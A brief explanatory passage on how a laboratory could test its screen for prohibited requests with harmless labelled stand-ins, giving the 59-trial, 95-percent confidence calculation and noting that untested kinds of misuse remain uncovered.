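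A laboratory could safely test its screen on a small scale by disconnecting the equipment and submitting harmless stand-in requests that its biosafety staff have labelled as prohibited. If the screen stopped all of 59 varied stand-ins, the laboratory could be 95 percent confident that the screen catches at least 95 percent of similar requests. The result wouldn't cover kinds of misuse that the staff hadn't thought to include.
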